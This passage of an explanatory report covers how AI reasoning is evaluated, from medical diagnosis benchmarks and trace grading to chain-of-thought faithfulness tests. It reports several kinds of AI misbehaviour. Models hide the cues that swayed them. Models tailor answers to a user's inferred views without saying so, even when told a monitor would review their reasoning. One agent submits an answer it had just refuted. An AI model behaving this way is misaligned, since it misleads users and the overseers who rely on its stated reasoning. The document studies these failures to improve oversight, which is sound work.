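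### Microsoft's diagnostic study

A system designed to ask for information can do much better. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO coordinates language models to ask questions, order tests and revise their diagnosis as results arrive. Physicians worked through simulated cases on the same benchmark.

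| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these figures and puts the number of complex cases at 304. The physicians worked alone, and the comparison didn't include teams of specialists. Textbooks and online references raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points, so the size of a model's lead depends partly on which resources physicians are allowed to use.

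The Microsoft figures measure whether the diagnosis was right, not how good the explanation was. The benchmark also records what the system asked for and estimates the cost of its tests, which can reveal differences between systems with similar accuracy. In Microsoft's earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model alone reached 78.6% accuracy with an estimated $7,850 of tests per case, while one version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% with an estimated $2,397. Their accuracy is nearly equal, but a patient would go through very different investigations.

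The study is strong evidence that a current system can find the right diagnosis in simulated cases. As EconoTimes points out, the study doesn't show whether patients would receive better treatment or recover more often.

### From one answer to a claim about the model

Someone who trusts a model because of its high score is usually making several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
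|---|---|
| This answer meets the criteria | An accurate grader and a clear rubric |
| The model usually gives such answers | Many new cases like those it will meet in use, with repeated runs |
| The process behind its answers is sound | Evidence that would look different if the process were unsound |
| It will do well on unlike cases | Tests on such cases, or a good reason to think its process carries over |

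The two physicians agreed on 79 of the 80 scores, which is excellent evidence that o1-preview's graded responses met the criteria. The evidence that it usually gives such responses is weaker than it would be from 80 independent cases, because the responses came from only 20 cases. A model with a true failure rate of 14% would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 20 of a set of independent cases, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. With 80 independent cases, the failure rate that gives the same chance is under 4%.

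The model may also have seen published cases during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this on a separate set of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The list of diagnoses from o1-preview included the right one in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. The difference could be due to chance, so they found no clear sign of memorisation, but they could have missed a modest effect.

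Testing a model on more cases of the same kind doesn't show whether its process is sound. If a model names dissection whenever it reads "tearing", and every test case with a dissection contains that word, a thousand correct answers are no better evidence of a sound process than a hundred. The evaluator has to change the case, or test the model in some other way, so that a sound process and a shortcut would give different results. A later section covers such tests.

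A sound process would be a good reason to expect a model to succeed on cases unlike those already tested, but it wouldn't guarantee success. A model might weigh the evidence in a complete case exactly as a specialist does, yet never have learned to ask for missing evidence. Evaluators can also test such cases directly, without examining the process, as Braitsch and colleagues did by making models request information. This works well for differences the evaluators have thought of.

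### How much a pass tells an evaluator

A little probability shows why a rising score can mean less. In an invented example, 60% of a model's answers come from a sound process, meaning one that relies on the relevant evidence in the case. The other 40% come from shortcuts. Answers from a sound process pass the rubric 90% of the time, and answers from shortcuts pass 60% of the time, since a shortcut often leads to an acceptable answer with an acceptable explanation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing answer came from a sound process is

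$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.54}{0.78} \approx 0.69$$

A pass raises the probability from 60% to 69%, which is useful but modest.

The developer then trains the model on the rubric. Suppose training teaches the model to write better explanations without changing how it reaches its answers. Shortcuts now pass 85% of the time, and the share of sound answers is still 60%:

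$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.4 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.54}{0.88} \approx 0.61$$

The pass rate rose from 78% to 88% after training, but a pass now barely changes the probability that an answer came from a sound process. Failures have also become less informative. A failed answer had a 27% chance of coming from a sound process before training, and now it has a 50% chance.

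Training could also have produced the same pass rate by improving the process. If shortcuts still passed only 60% of the time but 93% of answers now came from a sound process, the pass rate would again be 88%, and a passing answer would have a 95% chance of being sound. Grading more answers would estimate the pass rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find that out, the developer needs to know how often shortcuts pass, which requires a way to identify them other than the rubric.

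The conclusion depends on the invented numbers. If shortcuts almost never passed, a pass would be strong evidence of a sound process. That may be the case in mathematics, as Uesato and colleagues suspected. The example also assumes that the process matters, which many people would dispute.

### The case for judging outputs alone

Doctors are licensed on their performance, without anyone inspecting their brains. Examiners mark their papers and watch them with patients, and supervisors see how they do over several years. A doctor's own account of how they reached a diagnosis may be as unreliable as the marking sheets of the lecturers Bloxham and colleagues studied. If performance is good enough evidence for people, anyone who wants more from a model should explain why.

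One possible reply is that examiners do look beyond the written answer. In chart-stimulated recall, as Lang describes it in *Supplemental Digital Appendix 4* (2019), an evaluator reads a doctor's note about a real patient and then questions the doctor about the thinking behind it. But the doctor's answers are also outputs. Evaluators can question a model in the same way, and can also test it on thousands of altered cases, far too many for a human candidate. The reply therefore supports testing performance more widely, which defenders of output grading can accept.

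A better reason for treating models differently is that examiners have long experience of which abilities go together in people. A doctor who can explain why a case looks like a dissection will probably also know to order a scan and when to ask for help. It is much less certain that these abilities go together in models. Braitsch and colleagues note that models now score above 90% on questions styled on the American medical licensing exam, yet none scored above 68.1% on their blood-cancer cases. The scores aren't directly comparable, because those cases were meant to be exceptionally hard and most doctors would struggle with them too. Still, an examiner would expect a doctor with top exam marks to ask for the crucial test results, and can't assume the same of a model.

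The practical argument is harder to answer. A patient with a rare disease needs the right diagnosis and has little reason to care how the system found it. If MAI-DxO's lead over physicians carried over to real patients, a hospital that refused to use it until someone could explain its process would leave some patients misdiagnosed. Doctors don't usually insist on such explanations. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Evaluators who insist that a system reason like a specialist could also reject a good method simply because specialists don't use it.

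This argument is strong when the evidence is about results. Drug trials measure whether patients get better, and Microsoft measured whether the diagnosis was right. A reasoning rubric measures whether an answer contains certain things, which is further from what the patient needs. So someone who believes that only results matter can still distrust a perfect R-IDEA score.

The case for ignoring the process is clearest in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it. If the proof passes, it is correct, even if the model copied the idea, guessed it or found it after many failed attempts. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but after that, knowing how the model found the proof would not make them more confident in the theorem.

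The proof checker covers everything the theorem's correctness depends on, whereas a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. Even a checked proof doesn't show that the model will prove the next theorem, though this matters less in mathematics because people can check the next proof too.

### When output evidence is enough

Output evidence is enough when someone can check each answer fully before relying on it. A proof checker can do this. So can a lawyer who asks a model to find a clause in a contract and then reads the clause, if the only question is whether the clause exists. The lawyer would have to read the rest of the contract to find out whether another clause overrides it.

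A high score can also be enough when nobody checks each answer, provided that the claim is about average performance on a familiar kind of case. The tests then need to use new cases from the same source as the real ones and grade answers against facts such as the final diagnosis. Developers also shouldn't have trained the model on the score they cite as evidence. If these conditions hold, a hospital can compare the model's error rate with its doctors' and decide whether to use the model without settling how it reasons.

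Rare and serious failures are harder to rule out this way. To be 95% confident that a model makes a fatal mistake less than once in 1,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent cases without one. A large developer may be able to collect that many for a common task such as checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations. It probably can't for unusual emergencies, where evidence about the process becomes more valuable because it can reveal a dangerous shortcut before it causes a serious mistake.

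The same is true when conditions are likely to change, or when the answer doesn't show the fault, such as a test the model never ordered. In some of these situations, better output evidence would still be the most useful next step. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. Such a study could show whether the system's accuracy holds up with patients instead of written cases, even if it doesn't explain how the system reasons.

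## Grading the recorded steps

A trace may show that a model requested an important test result and then ignored it, which is rarely visible in the final answer. Traces matter most for agents, which are models that repeatedly call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. An agent's trace can run to dozens of messages, and the user may see only the last one.

### From a trace to a score

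The grader first splits the trace into steps. In a mathematical solution a step may be a line or a paragraph, while in an agent's log it is usually a message or a tool call. The grader then labels what each step does, such as proposing an explanation or reporting a measurement. Next it judges whether the step follows from the earlier ones and whether later steps use it. Finally, a rule combines these judgements into a score for the whole trace.

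To score a whole trace, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, while other graders use only the lowest probability. If a trace has ten steps and each gets 0.95, multiplication gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, but the minimum is still 0.95. Multiplication therefore penalises long traces even when no single step looks doubtful. The minimum avoids this, but it can't distinguish a trace with one doubtful step from one with five equally doubtful steps.

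*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir et al., 2026) uses a checklist of known errors instead. A model first reduces the trace to the steps that influenced the answer and tags it with keywords. It then compares the trace with the errors filed under those keywords and marks the trace wrong if it finds a single match. With checklists of about 250 errors per field, the grader was up to 11.6% better at identifying traces in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering that had led to wrong answers.

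The single-match rule can produce many false alarms. If the grader checks for 20 errors, and each has an independent 2% chance of matching a sound trace by mistake, it will mark about a third of sound traces wrong.

A more basic limit is that Sanders and colleagues built the checklists from errors in traces that ended in wrong answers, so the checklists are unlikely to include errors that usually leave the answer correct. Compression also discards the ideas that the model tried and dropped. That makes sense for predicting whether the answer is right, but a grader needs those ideas to judge whether the model had a good reason to drop them.

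### Valid steps in a poor investigation

Every step in a trace can be reasonable while the investigation as a whole is poor. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an unknown molecule. It asked a tool for molecules with the right chemical formula, and the tool returned 20, including the correct one. The agent mentioned the list, did a side calculation, and then started guessing structures one at a time instead of working through the candidates. Requesting a list and simulating a molecule are both valid steps, but the list had little effect on what the agent did next.

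A grader that scores steps separately will probably miss this, so Ríos-García and colleagues turned each trace into a graph, with steps as points and arrows showing which steps depend on which.

Their April 2026 study covers eight scientific domains. In four, the agent mainly had to carry out a known kind of procedure: simulating molecules, modelling a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

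Three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, completed more than 25,000 runs. Each was tested in two scaffolds, the software that formats prompts and relays tool calls. The agents did well when the task spelled out the procedure, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks. In a statistical model of success, the scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation, compared with 41.4% for reasoning ability, which the researchers measured with separate test questions.

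To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers sampled 626 traces from the scaffold that makes agents write out their thoughts. They used these labels.

| Label | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim or best guess that the agent could still revise |
| Test | An action that seeks new information |
| Evidence | The result that a tool returns |
| Judgement | An interpretation of a result |
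| Update | A change from one hypothesis to a revised one |
| Commitment | Settling on an answer without full support and refusing to revise it |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and supplied a quotation for every label. In a second pass, it drew the arrows, for example from a hypothesis to the test that examines it, or from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informs. In practice, an update is also an arrow, from the old hypothesis to the new one. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns.

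| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent collected evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and didn't test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

These habits changed little with the task. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of traces on procedural tasks and 60% on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that current agents can carry out scientific workflows but don't reason scientifically, and that outcome-based evaluations can't detect this.

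They also had agents continue from a replayed portion of an earlier run. In predicting the properties of materials, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results. On the spectra and ion tasks, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole successful run. Replaying most of a failed run cut their success rate on these tasks to 12% or less. This experiment doesn't depend on anyone's labels, and it suggests that the agents seldom recovered from mistakes. In the ion task, though, a failed run may also have used up much of the limited sample.

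### How much the percentages show

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one piece of evidence unused. It is easy to misread as the share of evidence that agents ignored, and the headline of Science News' report on this research, *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, encourages that reading. The labeller counts every tool result as evidence. If an agent collects 20 results in each trace and each result has an independent 5% chance of going unused, about 64% of traces will contain an unused result, even though the agent uses 95% of its results on average.

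Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, yet 81% of its traces contained unused evidence, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. This probably doesn't mean that Claude was more careless, because an agent that gathers more information has more chances to leave some of it unused.

The revision figure also needs context, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it, and a procedural task may not involve a hypothesis worth revising. A more telling measure is how often an agent ran into a contradiction and left it unresolved, which is much harder to excuse than an unused tool result. This happened in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. In one case, Claude noticed that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote "So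 this isn't isopropyl ester" and then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, blaming the mismatch on errors in the simulation.

The labels are less certain than they look. Three experts checked the model's labels in 25 traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of the labels and with one another on 92.6%, but Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067, barely above chance, because they accepted almost every label. With so few rejections, the check can't show whether they would reject the same labels. The check also seems to cover only the arrows that the model drew, while the finding about unused evidence depends on which arrows are missing.

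An arrow can be missing even when the agent used the result. The labeller had instructions to add one only when the text explicitly supported it, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it. A result that the agent used much later might fall outside the 20-message window. Even the example of the 20 molecules is debatable. The labeller recorded no use of the list, but the agent wrote that it was looking back at it and would focus on the molecules with methyl ester groups, so the list apparently did influence its search.

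The paper's figures also conflict. In an appendix table, Claude revises a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of traces and GPT-4o does so in 21%, but the figures in the appendix text are 4% and 1%. The table fits the headline figure of 26% better. GPT-OSS-120B's rate in the table is only 13%, which makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that the three models reason in much the same way.

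This grading compares the AI's steps with an ideal from the philosophy of science, such as Karl Popper's cycle of conjecture and refutation, rather than with the work of human scientists. Working scientists also leave results unused and hold on to favourite ideas. Without human traces labelled the same way, nobody knows whether 26% is low.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compares models with people on research ideas, though not on traces. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an expected effect doesn't exist), whereas people did so more freely. This fits the view that models rarely try to disprove their own ideas.

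All three models in the April study are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on current models. The nearest recent evidence is in a preprint, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), which describes 936 research agents that published studies on a common server and reviewed one another's work over twelve weeks. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. In the first participating laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections. That result isn't comparable with the 26%, because these agents worked for longer and had other agents checking their results. The corrections do show that agents can revise their claims without a person telling them to.

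So the April study is good evidence that three older models often left questions unresolved and sometimes submitted answers they had just refuted. It is much weaker evidence about how often current agents reason badly, or whether they do so more often than scientists.

### A working method with the wrong explanation

An agent can revise one belief properly and still explain its result incorrectly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and argues that evaluators should separately measure whether the result is right, whether the explanation is right, and whether the agent admits its uncertainty and revises its views when the evidence contradicts them.

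Eulig asked agents to use a physics simulator to find a way to distinguish two particles, muons and electrons, by the light they produce in ice. A detector records when each photon arrives. Light from a muon tends to start with a sharp burst, followed by a thin tail of late photons, while light from an electron arrives more diffusely over about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). One good measure is the early fraction, the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. The spread, the standard deviation of the arrival times, is less reliable.

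In episode 19, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, and Eulig's prompt included a false hint that electrons have the higher early fraction. The agent ran the simulations and got these early fractions.

| Distance from the detector | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

The agent correctly rejected the hint as wrong but still chose the spread as its main measure, for two reasons that its own results contradict. It claimed that the direction of the difference in early fractions wasn't reliable, although muons had the higher fraction at all three distances. It also claimed that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but the muons' spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely more than the electrons' 6.52.

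The spread did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, but not for the reason the agent gave. Most of the muons' spread comes from the few photons that arrive late. When Eulig pooled the data from many runs and removed the latest 5% of photons in each event, the muons' average spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Someone who believed the agent's explanation would expect the method to work best close to the detector, where it actually fails.

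A grader who only counted reasoning patterns would probably credit this trace with revising a belief after contrary evidence, since the agent did that with the hint. To find the fault, the grader has to compare the explanation in the final report with the numbers in the agent's tables. Someone who saw only the explanation would need to know the physics to doubt it.

Eulig found this pattern in 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. The abstract of *Position* on the conference's website lists 4 of the 8 Gemini episodes, but the full paper classes one Gemini episode as an ordinary failure because its result didn't hold up either. Eulig alone classified the episodes, which all involve one simulated task. Eulig acknowledges that the study shows that the failure exists but not how common it is.

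Eulig also proposes testing the agent's explanation in a way that doesn't rely on a reader's opinion of the argument. The evaluator uses the explanation to predict what happens under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it, then checks the prediction against the data for those conditions or a new simulation. In episode 19, the explanation implies that muons should have a clearly larger spread at 10 metres, but they don't.

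This check caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required recalculating the results with a measure already known to be good, which a scientist exploring a new problem may not have. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how well they would do on new ones. Passing doesn't prove an explanation, since a wrong one can still make a correct prediction. But the check takes little work, and it tests the explanation against the simulator instead of asking another model whether it sounds convincing.

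### When a right answer hides a bad step

Grading each step is meant to keep bad reasoning from getting credit just because the final answer is right. But the answer can still sway a grader whose job is to judge the steps. This is a form of outcome bias, which means judging a process by its result.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by damaging the reasoning in sound solutions to mathematics problems without changing the answers. They removed a fact from the problem, removed a step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one. This produced 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers.

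They gave these to three process reward models, trained to judge individual steps, and to Jev, the classifier from Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of graders. Jev judges a solution as a whole. The table gives the range across all four.

| What the grader had to judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 79–90% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 70–94% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 42–68% |
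| Circular argument, right answer | 74–91% |
| Missing step, right answer | 18–49% |

The graders caught most circular arguments but did very badly at detecting missing steps. In one problem, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution correctly calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1, one of the general reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested as graders, identified the gap but excused it on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

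Some teachers would also excuse a skipped step. Sun and colleagues' grading instructions for general models list "logical leaps" as an error, but none of the six examples shows marks being deducted for one. The 195 American adults the researchers asked to grade a set of easier problems were also close to chance on missing steps. Part of the low score may therefore reflect disagreement about how much a solution needs to spell out. Leaving out a step matters less in school mathematics than in medicine, where the missing step might be the reason for ruling out a dissection.

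Overall, the human graders correctly marked down 74.5% of flawed solutions with right answers and accepted 83.1% of sound ones. Among nine general reasoning models, the share of flawed solutions marked down ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. Newer models did better on the whole, so the bias may be shrinking. (The models graded harder problems than the people did, which makes a direct comparison unfair to the models.)

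### Why the answer sways the grader

Sun and colleagues tested whether the answer was responsible, using four open reasoning models. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, added 1 to the final answer, and left every other step unchanged. The model then rejected between 50% and 87% of them. This shows that the models' verdicts depended heavily on the answer, even though they were instructed to judge the reasoning. It doesn't show that they had detected the original flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection anyway.

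The researchers got similar results, between 52% and 86%, when they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal representation of the answer with the one that the wrong answer produced. In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or explained away the bad step, which may explain the bias.

That account fits general reasoning models, but a process reward model isn't supposed to work this way. Sun and colleagues offer two conjectures about why it fails. One is that it gives too little weight to what came before. Each step in a shuffled solution may be correct on its own, and so may the step after a gap.

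The other concerns the training labels. Paying people to mark steps is expensive, so developers often have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often it succeeds:

$$\text{score of step } t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

Strong models can repair a gap in the reasoning as they finish a solution. In the bike problem, nearly every completion after the gap would end with 25 miles, so the faulty step would get a high score. A process reward model trained on such labels learns to recognise steps that still allow a right answer, even if they don't follow from the earlier ones. The problem may get worse as the models that finish the solutions improve. Neither conjecture has been tested directly yet, and both matter for using step scores as rewards.

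When flawed reasoning is uncommon, most of a grader's warnings can be wrong. Of the four graders, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a small process reward model, caught the most flawed solutions with right answers (67.8%), but it also rejected 20.7% of sound solutions. If a developer used it to check 100 right answers, 10 of which rested on flawed reasoning, it would flag about 7 of the 10 flawed solutions and 19 of the 90 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

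A developer can test a trace grader for this bias before relying on it. Experts choose some sound traces with right answers, and the developer makes copies with known faults, such as a deleted step or a test result that the model never uses. The developer then changes the answer to a wrong one in some of the copies. If the grader catches a fault much more often when the answer is wrong, the answer is influencing its verdict. Hiding the answer from the grader may help, but only partly, because a capable model can often work it out from the remaining steps.

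## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A trace can consist entirely of good steps and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The model may have reached the answer first and then written an argument for it, or the argument may leave out the factor that decided it, such as a remark by the user. Careful reading won't reliably reveal either problem, so researchers change something in the question or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

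Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its answer. It is separate from whether the reasoning is sound. A trace about the man with tearing chest pain could be faithful or unfaithful, and sound or unsound, which gives four combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model cites the difference in blood pressure, and the difference did influence the diagnosis | The model cites the difference in blood pressure, but the word "tearing" alone determined the diagnosis |
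| Unsound | The model writes that tearing pain always means a dissection, and it does follow that rule | The model writes that most chest pain in men over 50 is a dissection, but it was really following the user's suggestion |

A grader who knows medicine can tell which row of this table an answer belongs in, but not which column. A stated bad rule is in some ways less dangerous than a sound argument the model didn't use, because a reviewer can spot the rule and the developer can try to fix it.

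Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example of a coherent explanation that misleads. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. Across their experiments, how plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it let them predict the model's other answers.

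### Adding a cue and looking for an admission

The best-known test adds a cue that favours a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues used it in 2023 to show that models would justify the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with an added line in which a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, a grader checks whether its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, acknowledges the professor's influence.

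*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without the cue, and cues that suggest a wrong answer, so that a switch is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. The score is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose trace acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all answers that switched to the cued option}}$$

If 40 of 500 answers switch and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge the cue, the rate is 25%. The other 460 questions don't count towards it.

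Zaman and Srivastava tried this on three small open models. In every combination of model, question set and cue, at least 80% of the traces for switched answers omitted the cue. They argue that these traces aren't necessarily unfaithful, because any short account of a very large computation has to omit things, so a missing cue may only mean that the trace is incomplete. If so, some traces should mention the cue when the model answers the same question many times. When the cue was the professor's suggestion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 traces nearly 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly increased mentions when the cue was in metadata or formatting.

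Even the 90% figure is of little use to someone reading a single trace. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue can influence the answer through a trace that doesn't mention the cue. Such a trace helps produce the answer, but a reader can't learn from it that the professor swayed the model.

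Agents also pick up cues from emails, files and other material they retrieve with tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

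All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the information came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues counted an answer as following the cue if it matched the user's preference. Each question had only two sides, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side at random would match half the time, and its trace would rightly contain no admission. In the four conditions, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. They reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but some of the missing admissions may still come from answers that the cue didn't influence. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had the largest gap at 77 percentage points,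 seldom followed cues from tools.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, inserted a mistake and let it continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with dots. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that text. Rewording the reasoning tests whether the model hides information in its exact phrasing, and replacing it with dots tests whether the model merely benefits from extra computing time. The researchers found no sign of either effect.

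In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people have at least four. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6% and picked a wrong option, so in this case its answer depended on the written steps.

The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, which makes reading that reasoning a less promising way to supervise capable models.

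*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found the opposite trend on a task that forces models to write down each step. The model tracks letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes the full arrangement after each one. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first swap, of boxes 1 and 2, gives B, A, C, D. Xin replaces that line with a wrong arrangement, such as C, A, B, D, and lets the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3, a model that relies on the written arrangement will give C, B, A, D, while one that tracks the boxes some other way will give B, C, A, D.

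Xin tested 25 open models. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the altered line 16% to 18% of the time in the smallest models, which have 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and 97% to 100% of the time in the largest, which have 14 billion. Part of this difference is competence, since a small model that loses track of the boxes can't follow an altered line correctly either. But among the more capable models, reliance on the altered line still rose with size when Xin counted only problems where the model's own earlier steps had been right.

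Both results make sense if models rely on written steps only when they need them. A large model can answer a school science question without any, so cutting its trace doesn't change the answer. With four or more swaps, none of the capable models in Xin's study did better than chance unless they wrote out the steps. This is reassuring evidence that models use their written steps in long calculations, though it comes from one artificial task and from models far smaller than the leading ones. It is weaker evidence about diagnoses that a model can recognise without working through steps.

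These tests can also penalise good reasoning. A model might correct the wrong arrangement and reach the right answer, and the evaluator would conclude that it wasn't relying on its trace. This hardly affected Xin's results, because no model corrected more than 6% of the errors, but it could matter for a stronger model that corrects them more often.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Cue tests produce less data as models improve, because newer models are harder to mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) uses a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. If an explanation reveals how a model makes a decision, it should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. The study with the BLT example used the same idea.

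A second model, the predictor, sees a case, the first model's answer and a slightly different case. It then forecasts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalised simulatability gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

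Here $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct forecasts with and without the explanations. Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 forecasts right without explanations and 79 with them. It gains 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. For a model whose answers are easier to guess, the predictor might go from 90 to 93, which also gives 30%. If misleading explanations lowered the number from 70 to 67, the NSG would be −10%.

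Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases described real people from public datasets, such as patients who might have heart disease, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The main results use explanations written for the user, but traces led to the same conclusion.

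Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong forecast. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. Among the stronger models, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG was then 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Only the difference, about 2 to 4 points, suggests that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders don't. (An outsider's explanation can still be accurate, since different models may weigh the evidence in similar ways.)

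NSG can be low even when the explanations are good, because nobody can perfectly forecast a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. If the best possible forecasts in the first example were right 91 times out of 100, the highest possible NSG would be 21/30, or 70%. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to reason more briefly. NSG fell in 11 of 15 settings, and in most of these, over half the drop occurred because the models' answers became less consistent.

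Their results also point to a weakness in NSG as a measure of faithfulness. When the altered case made a model change its answer, seeing the trace made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate, even before the training. The overall benefit must therefore have come from cases where the answer stayed the same, but a doctor would probably most want to know which findings would change the diagnosis.

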